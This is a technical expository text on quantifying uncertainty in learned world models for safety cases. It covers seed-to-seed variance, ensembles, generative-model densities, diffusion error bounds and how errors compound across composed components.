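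This result is about averages over many images. On one test image, 36 percent of the copies gave the right answer, so retraining could easily change the answer for that image. Equal average accuracy gives little assurance if a safety case depends on particular scenes. The result also depends on the test images resembling the training data. For 1,000 classifiers trained on the larger ImageNet collection, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 on sketches. Jordan's findings are therefore compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues, because retraining changes little on average for familiar kinds of images and more for unfamiliar ones.

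Generative models vary by a similar percentage. For *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred image generators and scored them with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. Across 25 separately trained copies of one generator, the standard deviation was 0.44 on an average score of 34.7. This was 3.2 times the variation from drawing new images from the same copy. The variation between copies stayed at roughly 1 to 2 percent of the average score with larger models and longer training. An error bar computed by sampling one generator many times is therefore too small for predicting how the next version will score.

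Dufour and colleagues also retrained the generator with the seed held fixed. Floating-point differences alone moved the weights by 5 to 6 percent of their overall size, although the FID barely changed. A recorded seed is therefore not enough to identify a model. FID summarizes a whole set of images in one number, so two generators with equal scores might still differ in how often they produce some rare event.

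There is less evidence about networks that model dynamics. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) tests networks that estimate the state of small dynamical systems from observations. Over four seeds, the standard deviation of the score stayed below 8 percent of its average. Fine-tuning a language model can be less stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item benchmark.

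Networks trained with different random seeds can vary much more in certified robustness than in accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They ran a verifier on 100 images per network to try to prove that small changes to an image wouldn't change the network's answer. For one size of change, the verifier certified an average of 54 percent of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, partly because Le and Cao stopped training each one when it reached 99.4 percent. The verifier had only five minutes per image, so a missing proof doesn't mean that the network was fragile. But a team that has certified one network can't assume that the verifier will do as well on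 another trained with a different seed.

### Possible responses

The most obvious response to training randomness is to freeze one set of weights and record its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if anyone alters the file. The hash identifies which model the evidence is about, but it isn't evidence that the model is good, since every set of weights has one. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a published simulator of a four-legged robot. Anyone can check that they have the released weights, but the release doesn't record which data they were trained on, so Singh couldn't count any of the released recordings as held-out data for that model.

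A team that plans to freeze one model could train ten and keep the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning the seed on the test. They also found that, on photographs of the surface of Mars, the correlation between a network's success on one half of the images and its success on the other half could be as low as 0.31. This is a good reason not to expect the same success rate on new images, but it doesn't undermine the certificates. If a sound verifier has certified an image for a particular set of weights, the certificate is true however the team found those weights.

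The team could keep all ten networks as an ensemble instead of choosing one, and treat them as a probability distribution over stochastic maps. To predict ten steps, it would draw one member, run it for all ten steps, and then repeat with other members. Averaging the members' predictions at every step would reproduce the 0.65 from the earlier example.

An ensemble contains only the variation that someone put into it, so members that share their data and architecture can make the same mistakes. The simulator that Singh audited estimates its uncertainty from the disagreement between five output layers on top of one shared network. This disagreement ranked predictions well by accuracy, but only 4.6 percent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 percent for a well-calibrated estimate. Averaging an ensemble into one predictor does make scores more stable. In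 the studies collected by Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, averaging cut the seed-to-seed standard deviation of one cancer classifier's score from 0.024 to 0.005, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a predictor with stable scores can still be consistently wrong, and D'Amour and colleagues point out that averaging good models with bad ones may do worse on a stress test than picking a good one.

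D'Amour et al. prefer to add requirements that exclude the unwanted models. In one case study, a network predicted kidney injury in hospital patients. Its predictions depended on the time of day at which staff took blood tests, more strongly with some random seeds than with others. In a preliminary experiment, a version that never received the time did just as well on held-out data. If underspecification is the problem, adding such a requirement can leave held-out performance intact, because some of the models that score well already meet it.

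It is hard to know what to require of a model. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) train several models together and penalise them for relying on the same input features, to reveal different ways of solving the task. Someone still has to choose between these models, and Teney and colleagues argue that held-out accuracy is not enough to do so without further assumptions. A bird classifier should probably use shape and ignore the background, whereas it may be sensible for a traffic sign classifier to rely on colour. A model that meets one requirement may also fail others. D'Amour and colleagues found that performance on one stress test was often a poor predictor of performance on another.

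Finally, the team could verify every model in some set, such as all the saved networks or all weights within a certain distance of the current ones. The proof needs no probabilities for the models, and it still holds if the team swaps one member for another. But it can only guarantee what is true of the worst member. In the example, the best bound covering both A and B is a 0.89 chance of failure. A proof about ten saved networks also doesn't cover an eleventh. A set large enough to contain anything that training might produce would probably include some useless networks, so few useful claims would be true of every member.

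### Evidence after retraining

Freezing the weights θ keeps the map k_θ fixed only until the next update. Retraining draws new weights θ′, and a proof about k_θ doesn't apply to k_θ′ unless it covered a set containing both or someone can bound the difference between the two maps. Test results have the same limitation. D'Amour and colleagues say a stress-test result should count as a statement about an individual saved model, not about its architecture or learning algorithm.

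In the example with two driving models, ten steps without a failure raise the probability that the car has model A from 0.5 to about 0.90, and lower the chance of failure on the next step from 0.1 to 0.019. If the team then retrains from scratch with a new seed, the chance goes back to 0.1, because the ten steps were evidence about the old weights, which are no longer in the car.

Even a small amount of further training can make a learned simulator unfit for training controllers while improving its predictions. Singh trained walking controllers inside the released robot simulator and inside modified copies of it, then tested them in a separate physics model. Controllers from the released simulator could walk, but after 20 steps of further training at the original learning rate, the simulator no longer produced controllers that could. Singh tested 18 such copies with varying amounts of further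 training. All of them predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced controllers that failed. This is one independent researcher's work on a single robot, with simulated data and a home-made physics model, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere.

Some evidence remains valid after retraining. Proofs about the hand-written controller are unaffected. If the proof about the whole car used only one stated property of the detector, such as a miss rate of at most 5 percent under given conditions, the team only has to re-establish that property for the new weights. Evidence about the training procedure also remains valid if the procedure and the data stay the same. For example, if 20 independent training runs all pass a test, the team can be 95 percent confident that at least 86 percent of future runs would pass it. That bound is far too weak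 for a one-in-a-million specification, and it often won't apply, because teams often retrain when they have new data.

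## Samplers and explicit densities

Freezing a component's weights fixes the distribution it returns for each input, but doesn't give an engineer a way to calculate with that distribution. Suppose a learned simulator generates possible paths for a pedestrian in a street scene. The engineer needs a sampler to draw a random path, and an explicit density to calculate how probable a particular path is. Many networks supply only a sampler, which is enough to run a world model forwards. Inferring the causes of an observation usually requires densities, because Bayes' rule uses the probability of the observation under each possible cause.

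### What each family supplies

*If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) compares the main families of generative model partly by where their randomness enters. In an autoregressive model, such as a language model, it enters last, when the sampler picks the next element. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of each element's probability given the ones before it, so a pedestrian who makes three moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 follows a path with probability 0.36. The sampler generates sequences with these probabilities only if it uses the network's probabilities unchanged, unlike the top-p sampler that never let the pedestrian step into the road.

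In a normalizing flow, the randomness enters first. The sampler draws z from a simple distribution and applies an invertible network f to get x = f(z). The density of x follows from the change-of-variables formula:

p_x(x) = p_z(f⁻¹(x)) · |d f⁻¹(x)/dx|

If a simulator computes a stopping distance of 30 + 2z metres from a standard normal z, a distance of 34 metres corresponds to z = 2, where the normal density is 0.054. The simulator doubles the length of every interval, so the density halves to 0.027 per metre. This factor of one half is the derivative of f⁻¹, the function that maps a distance back to z. With several dimensions, the derivative is replaced by the absolute value of the determinant of a matrix of partial derivatives, which measures how f⁻¹ scales volume. In a network with many layers, the logarithms of these values add up across the layers. Computing an exact density this way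 requires every layer to be invertible and have a determinant that is easy to compute, which limits what the network can express.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also starts from noise z, usually with far fewer dimensions than the output. A decoder network turns z into a mean, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise to it. The density of x is an average over every z that could have produced it, and for a large network nobody can calculate this integral. Training therefore uses a second network, the encoder, which returns an approximate distribution q(z | x) over the noise behind x. This gives a lower bound on the log density:

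log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The bound is lower than log p(x) by exactly KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)), the encoder's error. Suppose z and the added noise are both standard normal and the decoder returns z. The true distribution of z given x then has mean x/2 and variance 1/2. If the encoder gets the mean right but returns a variance of 1, the bound is 0.153 nats too low at every x, which makes the density 14 percent too low. This would ruin a safety case that used the density bound to limit the chance of a collision. The upper bound on that chance is 1 minus the lower bound on the chance of no collision, so it could never fall below 0.14.

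A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns noise into an output through a generator that need not be invertible. Training adjusts the generator until a second network, the discriminator, has trouble distinguishing the generator's outputs from real data. Neither generation nor training computes a density or a bound on one. Tewari's formulas show that a perfect discriminator would give the ratio of the real data's density to the generator's, but discriminators are imperfect in practice.

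A diffusion model is trained to remove noise. A fixed process adds Gaussian noise to real examples in many small steps, and the network learns to predict that noise. The sampler then removes noise step by step, usually adding a little fresh noise after each step. The density is again an integral, but over all the intermediate stages, and the training objective comes from a lower bound on that density.

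One can also run a diffusion model without adding fresh noise, and flow-matching models normally work this way. The network gives a velocity for each point and time, and the sample follows it from noise to output. This amounts to a normalizing flow with infinitely many thin layers, so it has an exact density. Along the path, the log density falls at a rate equal to the divergence of the velocity, which measures how fast neighbouring points spread apart. For example, a velocity of x ln 2 doubles every value over one unit of time and halves the density, as a single layer that multiplies by 2 would. For an image, this calculation takes derivatives with respect to every pixel at every step, and solving the equation numerically adds error. Unless the network is perfect, adding fresh noise generally changes the output distribution, so this density doesn't describe samplers that add noise.

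| Family | How it samples | Density of a given output |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | One element at a time | Exact |
| Normalizing flow | One pass | Exact |
| VAE | One pass | Lower bound |
| GAN | One pass | None |
| Diffusion, with fresh noise | Many steps | Lower bound |
| Flow matching, or diffusion without fresh noise | Many steps | Exact in principle, costly in practice |

### When a density exists

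A density is always relative to some measure of size, called the base measure. The 0.027 above is a probability per metre, so its base measure is length. According to the Radon–Nikodym theorem, a distribution has a density relative to a σ-finite base measure if every set of size zero also has probability zero. (σ-finite means that one can cut the space into countably many pieces of finite size.) *String Diagrams with Factorized Densities* (Sennesh and van de Meent, 2023) applies this to stochastic maps by requiring the condition to hold for each input. The entries of a finite probability table are its density relative to counting. But a simulator that always returns exactly 30 metres has no density relative to length, because that single point has length zero and probability 1.

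A generator that draws too few random numbers can also lack a density on its output space. Suppose a simulator predicts two quantities, such as how far a car's stopping time and stopping distance are from their usual values, but draws only one standard normal number u and returns (u, 2u). Every output lies on the line y = 2x. A density on the plane would have to integrate to 1 over this line, but the line has no area, so every function integrates to 0 over it. The outputs therefore have no density on the plane. They do have a density with respect to length along the line, which is normal with standard deviation √5.

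This applies to any network of the usual kinds whose noise has fewer dimensions than its output. A VAE is an exception only because its sampler adds noise to every output dimension at the end. If an engineer removes that noise to get cleaner outputs, the sampler no longer has a density.

Total variation and KL divergence are then nearly useless, as they were for the simulators that predicted stops at 30.0 and 30.1 metres. A second simulator that returns (u, 2.001u) makes almost the same predictions, but the total variation distance is 1 because the two lines cross at only one point.

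### Manifold overfitting

The usual way to fit an explicit density is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that give the training data the highest density. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, show how this can fail when the data lie on a manifold, a smooth shape with fewer dimensions than the space around it. In their simplest example the shape is just two points. The data are −1 with probability 0.3 and +1 with probability 0.7, and the model is a mixture of two normal distributions with a shared standard deviation σ. Once the two means sit on the data points, the density there grows without limit as σ shrinks, whatever the weights are. The average log-likelihoods are as follows:

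| Weights on −1 and +1 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 (correct) | 0.77 | 3.08 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 (wrong) | 0.19 | 2.49 |

The wrong model with narrow spikes has a higher likelihood than the correct one with wider spikes. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that this problem occurs in general. For any smooth distribution on an analytic manifold, however wrong, there is a sequence of ordinary densities that converges to it while the density at every point of the manifold goes to infinity. They construct the sequence by adding less and less Gaussian noise to the distribution. Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem, because those data lie on the same manifold and their likelihood rises too.

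The theorem shows that a model can have an enormous likelihood and still be wrong, but not that training will produce such a model. In the table, the correct weights give the highest likelihood at each fixed σ, so a training run that fully optimised the weights as the spikes narrowed would find them. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue that recovering the true distribution would be a coincidence, a claim that seems too strong for this example. But they also trained a VAE on the two points, and it gave +1 a probability of about 0.53 instead of 0.7, even after they rounded its outputs to the nearer point.

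Real data probably have this kind of structure, at least approximately. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that put the intrinsic dimension of common image datasets orders of magnitude below the number of pixels. The 2022 experiments found the same problem with data that were very close to a manifold but not exactly on it. Adding Gaussian noise to the training data gives them a true density, but that density is sharply peaked and hard to learn, and in the experiments adding noise did not solve the problem.

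Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues proposed a two-step remedy in 2022. First, an encoder compresses the data to as many dimensions as the manifold has, and a decoder learns to map it back. Maximum likelihood then fits a density to the compressed data, where the dimensions now match. They prove that this recovers the true distribution given unlimited data and sufficiently flexible networks. The method can also give some GANs a density, by using the generator as the decoder. The density is relative to area on the learned surface, so one can't directly compare its values with those of a model that has a different surface.

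### Learning a generator and learning an evaluator

On a computer, every output is one of finitely many strings of bits, so each has a definite probability, but that probability may be impossible to calculate in a reasonable time. In computer science, a generator is a program that turns random bits into samples, and an evaluator is a program that returns the probability of a given output. With unlimited computing time, one can turn a generator into an evaluator by trying every possible string of random bits and finding the fraction that produce a given output. With 100 random bits, there are about 10³⁰ strings to try.

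Kearns and colleagues (1994) showed that there is sometimes no efficient way to compute the probability that a sampler produces a given output. Tewari describes their example, a circuit in which each output bit is the OR of a few random input bits. With input bits a, b and c and outputs "a or b" and "b or c", both outputs are 1 for five of the eight possible inputs, so that output has probability 5/8. Larger circuits require solving counting problems of a kind that computer scientists believe to be intractable. If the number of inputs per gate is fixed, an efficient algorithm can learn a generator for such a distribution from samples, but no efficient algorithm can compute the output probabilities unless small circuits can solve every problem in the counting class #P. Complexity theorists commonly assume that they cannot, and this assumption does not involve cryptography.

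Cryptography can be used to construct distributions whose generators are hard to learn. A pseudorandom function is quick to compute with a secret key, but no efficient algorithm without the key can tell it from a random function. Kearns and colleagues considered strings made of a random x followed by f(x), where f is such a function. Anyone with the key can generate these strings, but a learner who has seen only examples cannot produce valid new ones, because that would require predicting f at a new input.

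Pirnay, Sweke and colleagues (2022), in *A super-polynomial quantum-classical separation for density modelling*, identify which assumptions rule out which kind of learner. When f returns one bit, an evaluator can be used to compute f(x) for any chosen x by comparing the probabilities of (x, 0) and (x, 1). So if f is hard to learn from examples, an evaluator is also hard to learn, though a generator may still be easy. The paper also proves that evaluators remain hard to learn even if f looks random only to someone who sees its values at random inputs, rather than inputs of their choice. Whether generators also remain hard to learn under this assumption is an open question.

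In these examples, the learner's difficulty is ignorance of f. Risteski and Vuong (2026), in *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*, show that sampling can be hard even for a learner who knows the formula. An Ising model assigns a value of +1 or −1 to each of N variables, with

P(x) ∝ exp(½ xᵀJx + hᵀx),

where J describes how the variables interact and h how each one leans. Given J and h, anyone can quickly calculate how much more probable one configuration is than another. Risteski and Vuong construct models for which no efficient learner can produce fresh, typical samples, even with J, h and a large number of training samples. They do this by building the verification step of a digital signature scheme into the interactions. A typical configuration then contains a message with a valid signature, so generating a new one amounts to forgery. The scheme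 is secure if the computational Diffie–Hellman problem is hard in certain groups, meaning that nobody can efficiently compute g^(αβ) from g, g^α and g^β.

The output of an efficient learner for these models almost always either matches a training example after a simple transformation or falls in a set that has negligible probability under the true model. Risteski and Vuong call the first outcome memorising and the second hallucinating. The hard models can lie arbitrarily close to a known boundary, where the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of J equals 1. Risteski and Vuong report that Koehler and colleagues (2025) and others had already shown that efficient learning is possible below this boundary. The 2025 work also found families in which learning to sample is easier than learning J and h, so neither task is always harder.

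These results rule out a general procedure that turns every sampler into a density or every density formula into a sampler, so a world model has to record which of the two each component supplies. They rely on worst-case constructions with hidden signatures, which street scenes don't contain, so they don't show that any particular component is hard to learn.

In terms of data rather than computing time, the gap largely disappears. Singh, Uppal and colleagues (2018), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation with Adversarial Losses*, compare the smallest worst-case errors that any sampler and any density estimator can achieve from the same n observations. Given a good sampler, one can draw a huge number of artificial samples and fit a density to them. The extra error goes to zero as the number of artificial samples grows, so estimating a density is no harder than sampling, up to a constant factor.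 The proof needs four conditions:

- The measure of error obeys the triangle inequality, at least up to a constant.
- With enough data, some estimator can learn every distribution in the class under consideration.
- One can draw as much input noise as one likes.
- Some nearly optimal samplers have output distributions that belong to the class.

Singh and colleagues call the last condition the most mysterious of the four. A sampler whose outputs lie on a line doesn't meet it if the class contains only smooth densities on the plane. The converse is often simple, because with unlimited computation one can sample from an estimated density.

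The result doesn't conflict with the cryptographic ones, because it allows unlimited computation. Even the number of artificial samples needed can be impractically large. For ten-dimensional densities with two derivatives, the error from n samples typically shrinks at the rate n^(−1/7), so halving it takes 128 times as many samples.

### Keeping the intermediate variables

A density for each component is still not enough for inference if composing the components discards the intermediate variables. In the braking example, a car with a person in its lane fails to stop in time with probability 0.069, of which missed detections account for 0.05. After a collision, an investigator would want to know whether the detector missed the person. The probability that it did is 0.05/0.069, or about 72 percent, but one can't compute this from the composed map because it sums over the detector's reports.

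Sennesh and van de Meent define a Markov category called **Joint** whose maps keep this information. Each map has two parts. A stochastic map f takes the input and produces a residual M, a record of the random draws made inside the component. A deterministic function k then computes the output from the input and the residual. Composing two components feeds the first one's output to the second and puts both residuals in a single record. For the car, the record contains the detector's report and the outcome of braking, with probability

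p(report, outcome | scene) = p(report | scene) · p(outcome | report).

Discarding the record gives back the ordinary stochastic map, so moving to **Joint** changes none of the probabilities already calculated.

Sennesh and van de Meent require each component's residual to have a density, and prove that the density of the whole record is the product of the components' densities. They place the requirement on residuals because densities on outputs don't compose well. Even a plain wire, which returns its input unchanged, has no output density on the real line. The generator with outputs (u, 2u) meets the requirement because its residual, u, has a normal density.

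In one example, a balance may have a fake coin on it. If all the coins are genuine, the balance reads exactly 0; otherwise its reading comes from a normal distribution. The readings alone have no density relative to length, because 0 has positive probability, but the record has a density relative to a base measure that treats exact zero as a separate outcome. The construction also supports questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

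It can't supply a density that a component lacks, though. If a world model contains a GAN, the record includes the GAN's input noise, whose density is known. But inferring what caused an observed image still requires the probability of the image, or a way to search for the noise that produced it.

### From score error to total variation

One can bound the distance between a diffusion model's samples and the true distribution without calculating the density of any output. The bound uses the score, which is the gradient of the log density and points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Predicting the noise in a sample is equivalent to estimating the score, up to a known factor.

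Let q be the true distribution of outputs for some input. Over a time T, the training process shrinks samples towards zero and adds Gaussian noise according to the equation dX = −X dt + √2 dW, where W is Brownian motion. Write q_t for the distribution at time t and π for the standard normal distribution. A sampler that started from q_T and ran this process in reverse with the exact score would return q. The actual sampler starts from π and uses a network's estimate of the score. If the average squared error of that estimate, taken over samples from q_t, is at most ε² at every t, then

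TV(output, q) ≤ √( ½ [ e^(−2T) · KL(q ‖ π) + T ε² ] ).

The proof first uses Girsanov's theorem, which compares random processes with the same noise but different drifts, to bound the KL divergence between the two whole trajectories by KL(q_T ‖ π) + Tε². The noising process shrinks the first term to at most e^(−2T) · KL(q ‖ π). Finally, keeping only the endpoint of a trajectory can't increase the KL divergence, and by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). With T = 5, KL(q ‖ π) = 10 nats and ε² = 0.001, the bound on the total variation distance is 0.052.

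The theorem has several assumptions, which differ in how easily an engineer can check them.

The estimated score must be regular enough for the reverse equation to have a well-defined solution. A bound on how fast the network's output can change with its input is sufficient, and it can be calculated from the weights.

**Exact simulation.** The sampler has to solve the reverse equation exactly, with fresh noise throughout. Real samplers take finite steps, and versions of the theorem that allow for this add a step-size term, which typically depends on how sharply the true score varies. If doubling the number of steps leaves the outputs unchanged, that is evidence that the steps are small enough, but it doesn't prove it. The argument also doesn't cover samplers without fresh noise, such as the one that underestimated the spread of stopping distances in the earlier toy case.

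**A finite KL divergence from q to π** requires q to have a density. A finite dataset can't establish this, because it can't distinguish a line from a very thin ribbon. If q lies on a line, one can stop the reverse process slightly early, but the theorem then bounds the distance to a blurred version of q, whose total variation distance from q is 1.

The assumption about **score error** is the most important and the hardest to check, because the training loss includes noise that no network could predict. Suppose the data are standard normal and a training example mixes data and noise equally. Even a perfect network then has a mean squared error of 0.5 in predicting the noise. A network with a loss of 0.51 is therefore only 0.01 worse than perfect, but someone who didn't know the data distribution could conclude only that the gap was between 0 and 0.51. An engineer can measure the score error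 directly if the network imitates a reference model whose score is available.

The loss is also usually an average over many inputs, while a stochastic map has a separate distribution for each input. A diffusion model could have a small average error over all street scenes but a large error for scenes with a child between parked cars. Even if the error were the same for every input, a bound of one in a million with the same KL divergence and T = 15 would require an average squared score error below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

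## What happens to errors when components are composed

The bound for diffusion models applies to a single component. A world model may contain dozens of components and run some of them hundreds of times, so engineers also need to know how large the total error can become.

Suppose each component is within total variation distance e of its reference model on every input. If n components run in sequence, one can simulate the learned system and the reference system side by side so that they agree at every step with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. The total variation distance between their complete trajectories is therefore at most

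1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, this is about 0.63. A car model that updates ten times a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds. To keep the error over those ten seconds below one in a million, every component would need an e of about 10⁻⁸.

### The coupling argument

The proof uses a coupling, which is a way of drawing two random variables together without changing the distribution of either. Take the coins P and Q from the first section, which land heads with probability 0.5 and 0.6. Draw one number U uniformly between 0 and 1, and let P land heads if U is below 0.5 and Q if U is below 0.6. Each coin still has the right probability of heads. They disagree only when U falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which has probability 0.1, the total variation distance between them. Any two distributions have a coupling in which the probability of disagreement equals their total variation distance.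 *Error Bounds for Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for Multimodal Distributions* (2015) relies on this standard fact.

If both systems start in the same state, one can couple their first outputs so that they differ with probability at most e. If the outputs agree, the second component gets the same input in both systems, and one can couple its outputs in the same way. The proof counts everything after the first disagreement as wrong. The chance of n agreements in a row is at least (1 − e)ⁿ, so the probability of any event differs between the two systems by at most 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. The argument works for any string diagram whose boxes run one after another, provided both systems have the same wiring. A hand-written controller that is identical in both systems has zero error, so it does not affect the bound.

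Reinforcement learning researchers call such results simulation lemmas, after a theorem that Kearns and Singh published in 2002. The usual proofs add the per-step error e at each of n steps, which gives a bound of ne. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this overcounts because it keeps adding error for runs that have already gone wrong. They instead track the overlap between the two distributions and show that each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − e of it. Suppose an agent earns up to 1 point per step and discounts future points by 1 percent per step, for a total of at most 100. With e = 0.01 and no error in the rewards, the model's estimate of this total could be off by up to 99 points under the older bound and about 50 under theirs.

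No tighter bound holds without further assumptions. In one example, the real system stays in a working state forever, while the model breaks permanently with probability e at each step. After n steps, the distance between them is exactly 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

The linear bound is still common because it is simple and nearly as good when ne is small. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses it to compare two ways of choosing between plans. Simulating H steps and then scoring the result gives an error of up to He plus the scoring error. A network that predicts the score directly has only its own error, which is not multiplied by H. But it provides no intermediate states, so its output can't be used to check whether the car hit something along the way.

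### Every input, or the average input

Engineers can rarely check that the error is at most e on every input. They usually measure the average error on test data. Suppose a learned vehicle simulator is exactly right on ordinary roads and always wrong on wet cobblestones, which make up 0.1 percent of the test data. Its average error is 0.001 and its worst-case error is 1. If a route planner sends the car over wet cobblestones on half of its trips, the simulator is wrong on half of the trips.

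Let c be the largest factor by which any input is more common in use than in the test data. The average error in use is at most c times the average error in testing. Here c is 0.5/0.001 = 500, and 500 × 0.001 gives the 0.5 above. If the test data contain no wet cobblestones, c is infinite and the test average puts no limit on the average error in use. Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues (2026), at the chip company Extropic, use a version of this factor in their error analysis in *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs*. They replace each step of a probabilistic program with a small trained model that the company's planned hardware could sample from.

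The coupling argument, however, needs only the component's average error over the inputs that the reference system supplies at each step, because the probability that the two systems first disagree at that step is at most this average. So it is enough to average over the situations that arise when the real car drives with the controller under assessment. Recordings of human drivers can't be used to compute this average, because people drive differently and end up in different situations.

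Error bounds in the literature often separate the model's error from the difference between the policy that collected the data and the policy under evaluation. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound with a term for each. *Memphis* (2026) describes a simulated environment for testing AI agents, which its designers built from situations that one model had reached in a real-world attempt. They distinguish bias, meaning departures from the facts they gave the simulator, from coverage, meaning whether the tested agents stay within the situations the original attempt reached. Audits of the simulator's logs can reveal bias. Coverage is harder to be sure of, since the original model worked at maximum reasoning effort over five shifts and the tested agents at medium effort over two. The designers did not estimate the one-step errors, so their bound identifies possible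 sources of error without giving a numerical limit.

### Why optimisation finds the bad regions

Optimisation favours errors that make a plan look better than it is, so a planner may encounter them more often than it would by chance. Suppose a route planner uses a simulator to find the fastest route on which a car can always stop in time. If the simulator overestimates grip on wet cobblestones, the planner will calculate that the car can safely go faster there and will choose those streets more often. If the simulator underestimates grip on gravel, the planner will avoid gravel, which makes the trip slightly slower but endangers nobody.

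When a planner chooses the plan with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if the model's errors are random and average zero. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The plan with the highest estimate is overrated by about 3.2 on average, compared with 1.5 when there are only ten plans. Searching more plans therefore makes the overestimate larger.

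If the error is small on every input, optimisation does limited harm. Lobel and Parr note that the best controller according to the model is then worse than the actual best by at most twice their bound. An average-case guarantee gives no such limit, because the engineers computed the average before the optimiser selected its inputs. The robot simulators that Singh trained further may be an example. They predicted motion better than the original simulator, but most of them produced controllers that failed.

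One common precaution is to keep rollouts short, and according to the 2022 survey, some researchers use fewer than ten steps. Another precaution is to drive with the new controller, record what happens and retrain the simulator. This removes the errors the optimiser has found, but the next round of optimisation may find others.

### Shift caused by upstream components

Upstream errors can also give a component unfamiliar inputs. Amico and colleagues describe how small errors in early steps put some probability on inputs that the reference system never produces. A later network trained only on the reference's inputs could output anything for those inputs. For example, a vehicle simulator that slightly exaggerates skidding may predict a sideways slide that appears in no recording, and its next prediction is unreliable because it starts from that slide.

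They suggest training each component first on the reference's inputs and then, late in training, on the inputs it receives from the other learned components. The second stage requires the right answers for inputs that the learned system produced. These are available if the reference is a program, but not if it is a set of recordings, as with their simulator of financial markets, because nobody can rerun a past market from a different starting point.

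Distribution shift caused by upstream errors does not increase the coupling bound, because the proof counts the run as failed before the shifted input arrives. Such shift matters more in systems that would otherwise recover from small errors.

### Errors that fade and errors that grow

Many systems do recover. If two cars enter a long straight road at slightly different speeds and both controllers aim for 50 km/h, the difference soon disappears. Amico and colleagues measure this with a contraction coefficient ρ. Passing two distributions through the same stochastic map multiplies their total variation distance by at most ρ, which is never more than 1. If every reference component has the same ρ < 1, the error settles below

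e + ρe + ρ²e + … = e/(1 − ρ).

With e = 0.01 and ρ = 0.9, this is 0.1 for any number of steps. The value of e must hold on the inputs that the learned system actually produces, so input shift caused by upstream components still matters. *Doeblin Curves* (2026) replaces the single ratio with a curve that bounds how often outputs disagree, given how often inputs disagree.

This bound covers only the state at one moment, while safety specifications often concern the whole history. The state can include "has crashed", but crashes are permanent, so a car that has crashed and one that hasn't stay in different states until the second crashes too. If crashes are rare, ρ is therefore close to 1. Lobel and Parr's worst case, in which the model breaks and never recovers, has the same structure.

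The Wasserstein distance can shrink or grow. Suppose each learned component is within Wasserstein distance e of its reference on every input, and each reference component is Lipschitz with constant L. This means that inputs a distance d apart give output distributions at most Ld apart. At each step, the existing error grows by a factor of at most L and the component adds at most e:

Wₙ ≤ L · Wₙ₋₁ + e.

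Starting from zero error, this adds up to e(1 + L + … + Lⁿ⁻¹), or

Wₙ ≤ e(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1),

and simply ne if L = 1. Lobel and Parr credit Asadi and colleagues (2018) with a related multi-step bound for Lipschitz models. If e is one centimetre, the bounds in metres are:

| Lipschitz constant | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| L = 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
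| L = 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

A small change in L affects the error far more than a small change in e. Halving e for the system with L = 1.1 would allow only about seven more steps before the error reached the same size.

The same formula holds if L is the Lipschitz constant of the learned network instead of the real world. This is useful because engineers may not know how sensitive the real world is to its inputs, but they can bound the network's constant from its weights. The error bound e then only has to hold on average over the reference system's inputs at each step. However, a bound computed from the weights is often much larger than the network's actual constant, and the formula raises it to the power n.

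A component that makes a sharp decision, such as a controller that brakes only when an obstacle is less than 30 metres away, has no finite Lipschitz constant. A bound on the Wasserstein distance at its input therefore gives no useful bound at its output, unless one can show that readings near the threshold are rare.

Errors also accumulate when a planner adds up a score over the trajectory. With L = 1 and e = 0.01, the error is 0.01 after one step, 0.02 after two and 0.50 after fifty, and these fifty errors sum to 12.75. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a bound of this form for simulators that predict a compressed internal state. The total error from the network that scores each state grows only linearly with the number of steps.

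### The chain rule for KL divergence

The KL divergence between two trajectories is exactly the sum of the average divergences at each step. Let P be the reference system and Q the learned one, both starting from the same distribution. Then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ E_{x ∼ P} [ KL( Pₜ(· | x) ‖ Qₜ(· | x) ) ],

where x is the input to step t. The expectation is under P, the first distribution, so each component's error counts only on inputs that the reference system produces, in proportion to how often it produces them. Errors on inputs that only the learned system would reach don't count at all.

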